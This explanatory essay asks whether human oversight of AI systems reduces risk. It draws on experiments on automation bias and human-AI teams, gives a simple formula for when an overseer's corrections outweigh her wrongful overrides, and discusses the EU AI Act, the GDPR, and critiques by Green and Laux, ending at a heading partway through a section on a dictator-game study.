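# Does human oversight of AI reduce risk? What experiments on people show

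## What human oversight is meant to do and how to tell whether it works

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person can monitor an AI system and change, stop or ignore its output. Some laws require it. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Such rules rest on the idea that a person watching an AI system will catch some of its mistakes before anyone gets hurt. Researchers in psychology, medicine, law and computer science have run experiments to test whether people actually do this. Their results are hard to interpret unless one first decides what counts as success.

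*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, describes two hospitals that use the same AI tool, "DocBot", to draft treatment plans. One hospital carries out the plans automatically. At the other, a doctor reads each plan and may change it. If she signs whatever DocBot proposes, patients at both hospitals get the same treatment, and her signature does not make the diagnosis more accurate. Many patients would still prefer the second hospital and trust its treatment more, and studies find that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part.

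Such a doctor has nominal control, meaning the formal power to decide or overrule, whether or not it changes outcomes. Oversight is effective if it lowers expected harm compared with using the same AI system without it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Oversight can also provide accountability. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) name two purposes for human control generally: preventing mistakes and making sure that someone answers for them when they happen. A hospital might reasonably want a doctor to answer for every plan even if she improved none of them, though this would not make the patients any safer.

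Human overseers may have no real power to intervene, or may have it and seldom use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score, which the EDPS treats as a classic case of undue deference. Agreement alone does not prove undue deference, because an officer who carefully checks every score and finds it sound will also agree with it. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which scores were wrong and what the officers did about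 them.

### Compared with what?

An experimenter can let the doctor work alone, let DocBot work alone, or have them work together. Comparing the pair with the doctor alone shows whether the tool helps her, which a hospital wants to know before it buys DocBot. Only comparing the pair with DocBot alone tests oversight, because it shows whether she lowers the risk of a system the hospital would otherwise run unattended. Comparing the doctor alone with DocBot alone shows which makes fewer mistakes, and so whether automation would raise or lower risk.

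Whether human oversight appears to work depends on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction before deciding 69%. Adding the AI to human judgement therefore raised accuracy by 14 points, but adding a human check to the AI lowered it by 4. When the same experimenters asked people to classify pictures of birds, with an AI that was again 73% accurate, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is consistent with these results but not tested by them.

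The hotel reviews are closer to the general pattern. The 2024 analysis pooled 106 experiments and measured differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. The combination fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better, and beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better. People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, so the 0.54 shortfall is fairly close to a general result for people overseeing an AI that is better than they are. However, it measures performance on tasks that researchers chose, and results varied too much between experiments for the average to reliably predict any particular case.

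Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. Where studies had also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The researchers audited only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A bigger limitation for oversight research is that only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow a comparison with the AI alone, so more than nine tenths of this evidence cannot show whether the human improved on the machine.

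Sometimes the omission is unavoidable because the law requires a human decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) works out what researchers can still learn by randomly varying whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation. They can measure how much the recommendation changes the person's error rate, but they can find only a range of possible values for the error rate of the AI alone. They cannot be more precise because the decision determines which outcome they observe, a difficulty statisticians call the selective labels problem. If the doctor replaces DocBot's plan and the patient recovers, nobody learns what the original plan would have done.

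### When corrections outweigh new mistakes

Suppose an experimenter knows which of the AI's outputs were wrong. An override is any decision by the overseer that differs from the AI's output. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the correction rate (the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects), and w the wrongful override rate (the share of its correct outputs that the overseer replaces with wrong decisions).

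Without her, accuracy is 1 − e. With her, correct results come from two places. A share 1 − e of the outputs was right to begin with, and she leaves a fraction 1 − w of these intact. A share e was wrong, and she repairs a fraction c of these. Hence

accuracy under oversight = (1 − e)(1 − w) + e·c

Subtracting 1 − e leaves e·c − (1 − e)·w, the errors she repairs minus the errors she introduces. Oversight raises accuracy only if

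e·c > (1 − e)·w

Suppose the doctor repairs half of DocBot's bad plans and spoils 3% of its good ones, so that c = 0.5 and w = 0.03. If DocBot errs in 10% of cases, then among 1,000 plans she repairs 50 and spoils 27, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92.3%. If the manufacturer then improves DocBot until it errs in only 1% of cases, she repairs 5 plans and spoils about 30, and accuracy falls from 99% to 96.5%. Her skill has not changed, but there are fewer bad plans for her to repair and more good ones for her to spoil. Her review lowers accuracy whenever DocBot's error rate is below w/(c + w), or about 5.7%.

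The condition is equivalent to c/w > (1 − e)/e. The overseer must therefore be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one if the error rate is 10%, and more than 99 times as likely if it is 1%. The doctor in the example has a ratio of about 17, which is high enough for a 10% error rate but far too low for 1%.

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, and they seldom are. Let M be the harm from an AI error that goes through and R the harm from a wrongful override. The AI alone causes expected harm of e·M per case. With an overseer the figure is e·(1 − c)·M + (1 − e)·w·R, so oversight reduces harm if

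e·c·M > (1 − e)·w·R

At an error rate of 1%, the doctor still does more good than harm if a missed error is about six times as harmful as a wrongful override. It could easily be, since DocBot might prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to, while the doctor's needless change might swap one adequate drug for another. The table keeps the doctor's c and w fixed and varies the machine's error rate.

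| AI error rate | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy with overseer | Oversight reduces harm if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 92.3% | 0.5 times a wrongful override |
| 5% | 95% | 94.7% | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 99% | 96.5% | 6 times |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 97.0% | 60 times |

M should be the harm from the errors that the overseer catches. If she catches the trivial ones and misses the grave ones, an average over all errors overstates the benefit of her review. Reviewing also takes her time, and if it delays urgent treatment, it can do harm even when she changes nothing.

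Being more suspicious may not make her a better overseer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain why using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error on given evidence). A stern instruction to be vigilant may shift only her response bias, and then c and w rise together. If the error rate is 1% and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point in w cancels the benefit of a ten-point rise in c. Greater sensitivity would let her correct more errors without spoiling more correct outputs.

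The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of whether oversight works. If a system errs in 5% of its plans and a doctor overrules 5% of them, she may be catching every error or picking plans at random.

### Why overseers defer, and why they rebel

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice with too little checking, and it produces over-reliance. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, repeats a standard distinction between two resulting errors. The doctor makes an omission error if DocBot fails to flag a dangerous drug interaction and she therefore misses it. She makes a commission error if DocBot recommends a wrong dose and she prescribes it. Both errors lower c. A machine can still bring a net benefit despite automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) found in *Automation bias* that most research on clinical decision support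 reports better overall performance but often overlooks the new errors the support introduces.

The bias also undermines the assumption that c stays constant while e falls. Sterz and her co-authors point out that people who work with a reliable system have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that users are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and at the end of a shift. Suppose the doctor comes to rely on the improved DocBot and repairs only a fifth of its bad plans. With w still at 3%, a missed error must now do about fifteen times as much harm as a wrongful override for her presence to reduce overall harm. She might also override fewer good plans, so the net effect has to be measured.

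Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, has the opposite effect. A doctor with this tendency replaces many of DocBot's plans, including good ones, so w goes up. She also repairs a few bad plans, but when the system is accurate, these repairs do not make up for the harm of replacing good ones.

Reactance can look the same from the outside but has a different cause. It is the urge to act against a perceived threat to one's freedom, which *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* traces to a desire for autonomy. The doctor might think highly of DocBot and still resist if it presented its plans as orders. Reactance may matter even more when an AI makes a personalised prediction, which is a forecast of what a particular person will choose rather than advice on what to choose. A person who learns of the forecast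 can defy it merely to show that it does not bind them, even if doing so leaves them worse off.

The sense of control is the feeling that one's own choices bring about the outcome. Psychologists call it the "sense of agency", which *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes as a feeling of being in the driving seat. People can have this feeling without being able to affect the outcome. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) tracked people's movements while a cursor either followed those movements or moved independently, and asked them to judge their control over it. Participants could feel in control of an independent cursor when its path happened to correlate with their movements. Yon, Bunce and Press attribute this to people's sensitivity to correlations, some of which are accidental, rather than to an inflated view of themselves.

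Still, the feeling of control is sometimes accurate. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on the oversight of drones, participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than those who had a meaningful choice. Most research on the sense of agency concerns simple movements and their effects, as *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* observes, so its findings apply to a doctor's judgement only by analogy. In any case, a questionnaire on how much control people feel measures neither c nor w.

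### What an overseer needs

Sterz and her co-authors propose four conditions that a person overseeing AI must meet to be able to reduce risk.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier.
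- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation to see that a risk exists and which action would reduce it. She need not know everything. Gaube and her co-authors split this requirement further: the warning sign must be available to her, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does tedium. A job watching over a fleet of self-driving cars may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind wanders.
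- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. A racist who overrules an admissions system to keep out applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, and makes things worse.

In this account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so it sums up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and workplaces can erode them unintentionally. If the doctor has to file a report each time she departs from DocBot's advice, she may let a doubtful plan pass. The EDPS notes that operators also hesitate to override a system because they fear it might later prove right.

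The conditions help to explain why oversight fails the numerical test. An overseer without causal power has a c and a w of zero, so accuracy does not change. One who lacks epistemic access cannot tell good outputs from bad, so she overrides both alike. But the conditions cannot replace the test, because they require "sufficient" knowledge, and how much is sufficient depends on e. The same knowledge that made the doctor useful when DocBot erred in 10% of cases would lead her to reduce accuracy if it erred in 1%. Sterz and her co-authors leave the term vague on purpose, so that it can fit different settings. As a result, nobody can confirm from a job description alone that an overseer is effective.

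Epistemic access in particular is harder to get than it seems. Kandul and colleagues had 119 students play a computer game about landing a spaceship on the moon. The students then watched the first part of recorded landings, some by an AI and some by a human player, and guessed whether each would succeed. They correctly predicted 54.2% of the AI's failures and 65.9% of the human's, and 61.6% of the AI's successes and 69.8% of the human's. The researchers had adjusted the AI so that it landed no better than people did, but it flew differently, often touching down outside the target and sliding across the ground into it. When asked how well they had done, the students showed no awareness that the AI had been harder to predict.

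Nobody in this experiment could intervene, but the formula gives an idea of what would have happened if the students had taken over whenever they expected the AI to fail. Assume that each takeover would have saved the landing if the AI was going to fail and ruined it otherwise. Then c would be 0.542 and w would be 0.384, and the takeovers would have increased the number of safe landings only if the AI failed more than 41% of the time. The threshold for the human pilot would be 31%. The students were novices giving only part of their attention to an unfamiliar game. Trained overseers should do better, but how much better needs to be established before relying on them.

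### What a behavioural experiment can measure

The strength of an experiment is randomisation. If experimenters choose at random which doctors may overrule DocBot, the two groups will not differ systematically in any other way, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is the effect of that power. Experimenters can test the effect of a time limit, a warning, an explanation or a change in DocBot's accuracy in the same way. If they also know the right answers, they can calculate c and w directly. Researchers who observe ordinary workplaces can rarely isolate such effects, because offices that give people more discretion also differ in many other ways.

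Experiments are mostly too small to show whether oversight prevents rare disasters. Suppose a certain catastrophic error goes uncaught once in 10,000 decisions. An experiment with 3,000 decisions will probably include no such cases. A researcher would need roughly 470,000 decisions in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that oversight halves the rate. Experimenters therefore plant errors, but this changes the behavior they want to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a well-known study of this type, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Accuracy on those cases dropped steeply, even among very experienced radiologists, which is good evidence of automation bias. It is weaker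 evidence of how often radiologists would catch a real product's errors, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, and people may well check even less carefully when a tool errs only once in a hundred cases.

Most experiments are too short to show how habits form. A session with the lunar lander lasted about an hour, while a doctor might oversee DocBot for years. In that time she might grow bored, lose the skill to draft a plan herself, or learn where the system goes wrong. Vaccaro and her co-authors say that their pooled results for generative AI do not establish what happens to learning, skill retention or the performance of organisations.

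The typical experiment also leaves out institutions, because it tests one person facing one output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight from the work of developers who watch for a gradual decline in accuracy and compliance officers who can order retraining. A doctor who corrects one plan helps one patient, but if she also reports the fault and the supplier repairs it, she protects thousands. An experiment that ends with her decision leaves out that wider benefit. Experiments can also overstate the benefit of oversight, because participants usually have time to read the case, while a doctor at the end of a night shift, with forty plans in the queue and a manager who rewards speed, may not.

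## Why regulators rely on human oversight

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, and most of the duties it imposes concern systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. These duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system, as a hospital would use DocBot.

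### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article's first paragraph requires high-risk systems, including their interfaces, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The second sets the aim of oversight, which is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", in particular where those risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. Legislators therefore meant oversight to back up the Act's other safeguards. This aim is close to effective oversight as defined above, but Article 14 does not specify how much an overseer must reduce risk.

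Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The doctor reviewing DocBot's plans would have to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must be free not to use DocBot in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its plan. She must also be able to halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. These abilities correspond to causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and her co-authors proposed. Article 14 has little on the other two, and it does not require the doctor to be rested enough to act on her judgement or to want to reduce the risk.

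The paragraph also mentions automation bias by name. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system too much. This is an unusual legal requirement because it concerns what overseers are aware of, not what they do. On a literal reading, a doctor who knows about automation bias and still signs every plan would satisfy it.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose one reviewer rejects 70% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If two such reviewers work independently, both miss a false match in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, so the correction rate rises from 70% to 91%. The wrongful override rate nearly doubles, to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. That is a good trade if a false match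 leads to an arrest and a wrongly rejected one only to a delay. But if the second reviewer goes along with the first, the correction rate stays at 70%. EU or national law may waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although people in these fields can lose their liberty because of a false match.

### How provider and deployer share the work

The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital that deploys a system, for example, must use it according to its instructions, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger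 health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

The provider knows the system but doesn't know the working conditions on the ward. The hospital decides how many plans the doctor reviews in an hour and whether she has to justify each override, and Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors the overseers catch. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) list this division of duties as a weakness of the Act, along with its lack of provisions on organisational oversight and on how long human oversight should last.

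### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

No provider or deployer has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties shortly before the first of them were due to begin in August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though the rule differs for systems intended for public authorities. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it.

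The Omnibus did not change Article 14. The Commission's page marks amended passages and shows none in that article, and the copy of Article 26 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still has the duty to appoint competent and trained overseers in the same words. Two changes elsewhere could affect oversight indirectly. First, the Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and it now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding. The recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, cite the burden on smaller firms. Second, the recitals provide for the Commission to limit specific requirements for AI in products where other EU safety law protects people equally well.

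Companies must wait for technical standards to learn what "effectively" means. The authorities presume that a system meets a requirement of the Act if it conforms to the matching harmonised standard, which is one that the EU has published in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management. The standard on oversight is still a draft, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comment in Germany. The DIN table of contents separates retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, and includes clauses on the independence of biometric reviewers and on testing for automation bias.

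Official guidance is thin as well. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and concern which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has yet to publish guidelines on the requirements themselves. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14. In June 2026, ISO, the international standards body, was about to publish general guidance on human oversight for organisations of any type.

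### When a human decides whether a rule applies

Data protection law gave people a right to human involvement long before the AI Act. A 1995 EU directive restricted fully automated decisions. In its 1992 amended proposal for that directive, the Commission warned that a computer's result can seem so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, keeps the restriction. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view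 and contest the decision.

Human involvement therefore determines whether Article 22 applies at all. A bank that lets software refuse loans is covered, but it may not be if an employee makes the final decision. The cheapest way to avoid the rule is to pay someone to approve whatever the software decides, so the rule encourages nominal oversight. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

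The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain its data about her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor. Had the Court ruled otherwise, the woman would have been entitled to an explanation only from the lender, which, unlike SCHUFA, could not give one.

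The judgment focuses on what lenders do with a score, which is more informative than a job description. But as with the Durham police, frequent agreement with the scores does not prove that staff defer to them too much. A court could learn more from how staff treated the scores that turned out to be wrong.

A hospital cannot take an AI system out of the AI Act's high-risk category by adding a doctor to oversee it. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change the system's purpose. The Act requires oversight of systems already classed as high-risk, whereas the GDPR restricts decisions made without a human. Under the AI Act, an organisation therefore has less to gain from appointing an overseer with no real influence than it does under the GDPR, though it might still do so to comply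 cheaply.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. In return, people must be able to learn about a significant decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. So much of the human work moves from before the decision to after it. That may work well for an applicant whom a bank has wrongly refused a loan, since she has a reason to complain, but it doesn't catch loans wrongly granted, because nobody appeals against those.

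### The case for having a person there

The simplest argument for human oversight is that people can catch mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of software that searches airline passenger records for potential criminals. It produces only probabilities, and police officers review its results before deciding whom to investigate. An officer may know something not in the data, or notice that the software keeps flagging people of one nationality. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that officers may also trust the software too much, lack time or know too little to challenge it, but note that regulators still seem to prefer the extra safeguard.

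Regulators also rely on human oversight for accountability. Nobody can sue software or deter it with a fine, and if no identifiable person or organisation answers for a wrong diagnosis, the patient may get no compensation. Human oversight also gives people someone to argue with. A rejected applicant can point out that the system has confused her with her sister, and a person who listens can correct the mistake.

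The argument from dignity is that a decision about a person's life should come from someone who can understand that life. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who learns that a failing student is looking after siblings at home and extends the deadlines. A system that applied the same standard to everyone might have predicted the student's grades perfectly and still treated the student badly. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so one could accept it while doubting that human review reduces error at all.

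Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price sort such reasons into nine roles in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article. A person might

- correct a system's errors, including its biases and its failures in unusual situations;
- take over or shut the system down in an emergency;
- give reasons that make a decision legitimate;
- protect the dignity of those affected;
- bear liability or blame;
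- stand in for human values, or show that somebody has done something;
- slow the process down;
- keep a job that would otherwise disappear;
- help other people to deal with the system.

These roles need different designs. Someone meant to slow a process down should have many chances to interrupt it, while someone who takes over in an emergency has to act quickly and needs regular practice. A hospital that wants its doctor to explain DocBot's plans to patients must give her time with patients, which leaves less time for checking doses. Crootof and her co-authors complain that lawmakers often insert a human without deciding what role that person should play. They also warn that pairing a human with a machine can combine their weaknesses as well as their strengths.

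Some of the roles can harm the person who fills them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a collision. If the hospital gives a doctor forty plans to sign in an hour and one kills a patient, her signature makes it easy to blame her and overlook whoever set the pace. This kind of accountability may even increase the risk, because it gives the people who could improve the system less reason to do so.

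The AI Act relies mainly on error correction. Article 14 mentions neither dignity nor contestability. In-Mind criticises this as a narrow focus on risk mitigation, which is the purpose with the weakest evidence. The Act's first recital also lists encouraging people to adopt trustworthy AI as a goal, and an overseer can raise public trust whether or not she improves the results.

### Green's objection

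Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green argues that they all rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms. He concludes from the experimental evidence that they mostly cannot. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and sometimes do so in ways that increase racial disparities. Explanations and training, which policymakers often propose as remedies, had not reliably solved the problem.

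Green also thinks that oversight policies can make matters worse, because they give officials a reason to adopt an algorithm they might otherwise have rejected, on the assumption that a human will catch its errors. When the algorithm fails, the agency can blame the official who made the final decision, and the vendor can say it only sold advice. The Wisconsin Supreme Court used similar reasoning about human oversight in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, even though the company kept its method secret, partly because judges remained free to depart from the score.

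He proposes overseeing the institution that uses the algorithm. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject this justification. An agency that could not show that its staff catch errors would not be allowed to rely on them as a safeguard.

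The testing he asks for does not have to be very large. Suppose the hospital gives its doctors 1,100 of DocBot's plans, including 100 it knows are wrong, and they correct half of the wrong plans and spoil 3% of the rest. If each review counts as an independent trial, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for c and 1 point for w. If DocBot's error rate were 10%, the doctors would slightly raise accuracy even with both rates at the unfavourable ends of these ranges. If it were 1%, they would lower accuracy even with both rates at the favourable ends, so the hospital would get a clear answer in either case. A real test would need more cases because doctors differ from one another, and people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. The hospital would still learn far more from such a test than from a certificate of training.

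Green's conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her co-authors, published two years later, supports him where the AI is better than the person, which is often the reason for buying it. Where people were the better judges, however, combining them with AI produced gains. A survey of policies cannot settle whether a particular overseer helps. This makes his demand for prior testing stronger, since a general presumption against overseers would be as untested as the presumption in their favour. (The European Commission has since run its own experiment on the question, with professionals in hiring and lending.)

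The criticism that oversight legitimises bad systems applies less to the AI Act than to many of the policies Green surveyed, because a provider cannot use the promise of an overseer to avoid the Act's requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. A provider could still be tempted to leave a known fault in place on the assumption that a human will deal with it. Green's proposal is also limited to government agencies, and it is hard to imagine a public vote on every private employer's hiring software.

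### Planning for overseers who fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of the evidence against overseers but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he observes that democracies do not expect officials to be reliable, so they limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions to keep the system working tolerably even when officials are incompetent or dishonest. He proposes treating overseers the same way and derives six principles from democratic theory: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency.

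A hospital following these principles might require doctors to record their reasons, rotate the job of reviewing DocBot, have two people review the riskiest plans and publish how often reviewers miss errors. Laux also distinguishes constitutive involvement, where there is no decision until a person acts, from involvement that corrects a decision which would otherwise stand. If a doctor has to approve each plan before it takes effect, a careless one might approve anything. A careless doctor won't look at the plans at all if they take effect unless she objects. Auditing approved plans would help with the first problem, and alerting doctors to doubtful plans would help with the second.

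The principles seem better suited to overseers who are lazy, biased or under pressure than to those who cannot see the error. Two doctors who both fail to recognise a dangerous dose are no better than one, and the same is true of two biometric reviewers who make the same mistakes. Written reasons could backfire if the hospital asks for them only when a doctor departs from the advice. Laux's argument is about institutional design, and he does not test whether the six principles reduce the number of uncaught errors. Publishing the reviewers' results would at least produce the evidence that Green wants.

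### Can a regulator enforce awareness?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act's clause on automation bias makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although many of its causes lie with the deployer. A software company can put a warning in the manual and on the screen, but it cannot stop a hospital from cutting the review time to thirty seconds.

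An inspector would also struggle to prove that automation bias caused a particular harm. Suppose a doctor approves a plan containing a wrong dose. She may have trusted DocBot too much, or she may have examined the plan closely and made the same mistake she would have made alone. The single case looks the same either way. Showing that she was unaware of the bias would be even harder. The inspector can check whether she attended a course, but that establishes little about what she had in mind on a night shift eight months later. Even if she was fully aware of the bias, she might have been no better at spotting wrong doses. *Effective* is no easier to define than *aware*. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes clear standards for either as a remaining challenge and says that tests of compliance are likely to be complex.

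Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias and hold deployers as well as providers responsible. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly. A regulator could do so by comparing error rates when comparable doctors judge the same cases with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none. If they make many more errors with wrong advice than with none, the advice is misleading them, whatever any individual doctor was thinking. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias is a step towards this approach. However, harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company that follows this one will need to know what result counts as a pass. The pass mark should depend on how often the company's system errs.

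## The dictator-game experiment: a predicted choice and a human gatekeeper

So far the overseer has been someone who checks an AI's output before it affects another person. An AI system can also predict what that person will do. Suppose DocBot forecasts that a patient will stop taking her tablets. Seeing the forecast may change her decision, so a hospital could appoint someone to decide whether patients see such forecasts. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) examines how people react to a personalised prediction, and whether it matters that a human decided to show or withhold it.

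The experiment used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The 754 participants, from Britain and the United States, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each decided how many of 200 points, worth a penny each, to send to an anonymous stranger. After everyone had decided, the computer randomly selected whose decision counted. Participants also got a fixed £1.50 for a session of about ten minutes.

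Before deciding, participants answered nine questions about themselves, including their age, education, income, religion and number of siblings. All then read that an AI tool could use such answers to predict how much a person would send. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group learned that they would not receive a prediction. The second pressed a button and saw one, for example "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." The third read that a human expert, described as someone who regularly uses AI tools, had tested the tool and decided whether they would see its prediction. Some of this group saw the prediction with a note that the expert had found the tool helpful. The others read that the expert had not found it helpful and had decided against showing the prediction.

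### A classifier that nearly always gave the same answer

To build the tool, the researchers collected 33 datasets from earlier dictator games, with about 15,700 decisions. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into categories, on 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest. It predicted whether a person would send up to 25% of the money, between 25% and 50%, or more than 50%, and was right 61.7% of the time.

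Participants read that the tool was about 85.1% more accurate than a random guess. This is correct, since the tool was right 61.7% of the time and a random guess among three ranges is right 33.3% of the time. But a hurried reader could easily think the tool was right 85% of the time. A random guess is also a poor benchmark, because the ranges were not equally common. About 70% of the training decisions lay in the middle range, 20% in the lowest and 10% in the highest. A rule that ignored the questionnaire and always predicted the middle range would have been right about 70% of the time, more often than the tool.

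In the experiment the classifier came close to following that rule. It put 710 of the 754 participants (94%) in the middle range, so nearly everyone had the same prediction even though the software computed each one from that person's answers. The training data may partly explain this. For example, only four of the 33 datasets recorded how many siblings people had, so the researchers had to estimate that number for more than 90% of the decisions.

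Participants did not know any of this, so the experiment can still test how people react when they believe an AI has predicted their choice. But it tested the effect of telling people that an AI predicted they would give away between a quarter and a half of the money. People might react quite differently to an AI that had read their messages for years and named the exact amount.

### Why a forecast might change a choice

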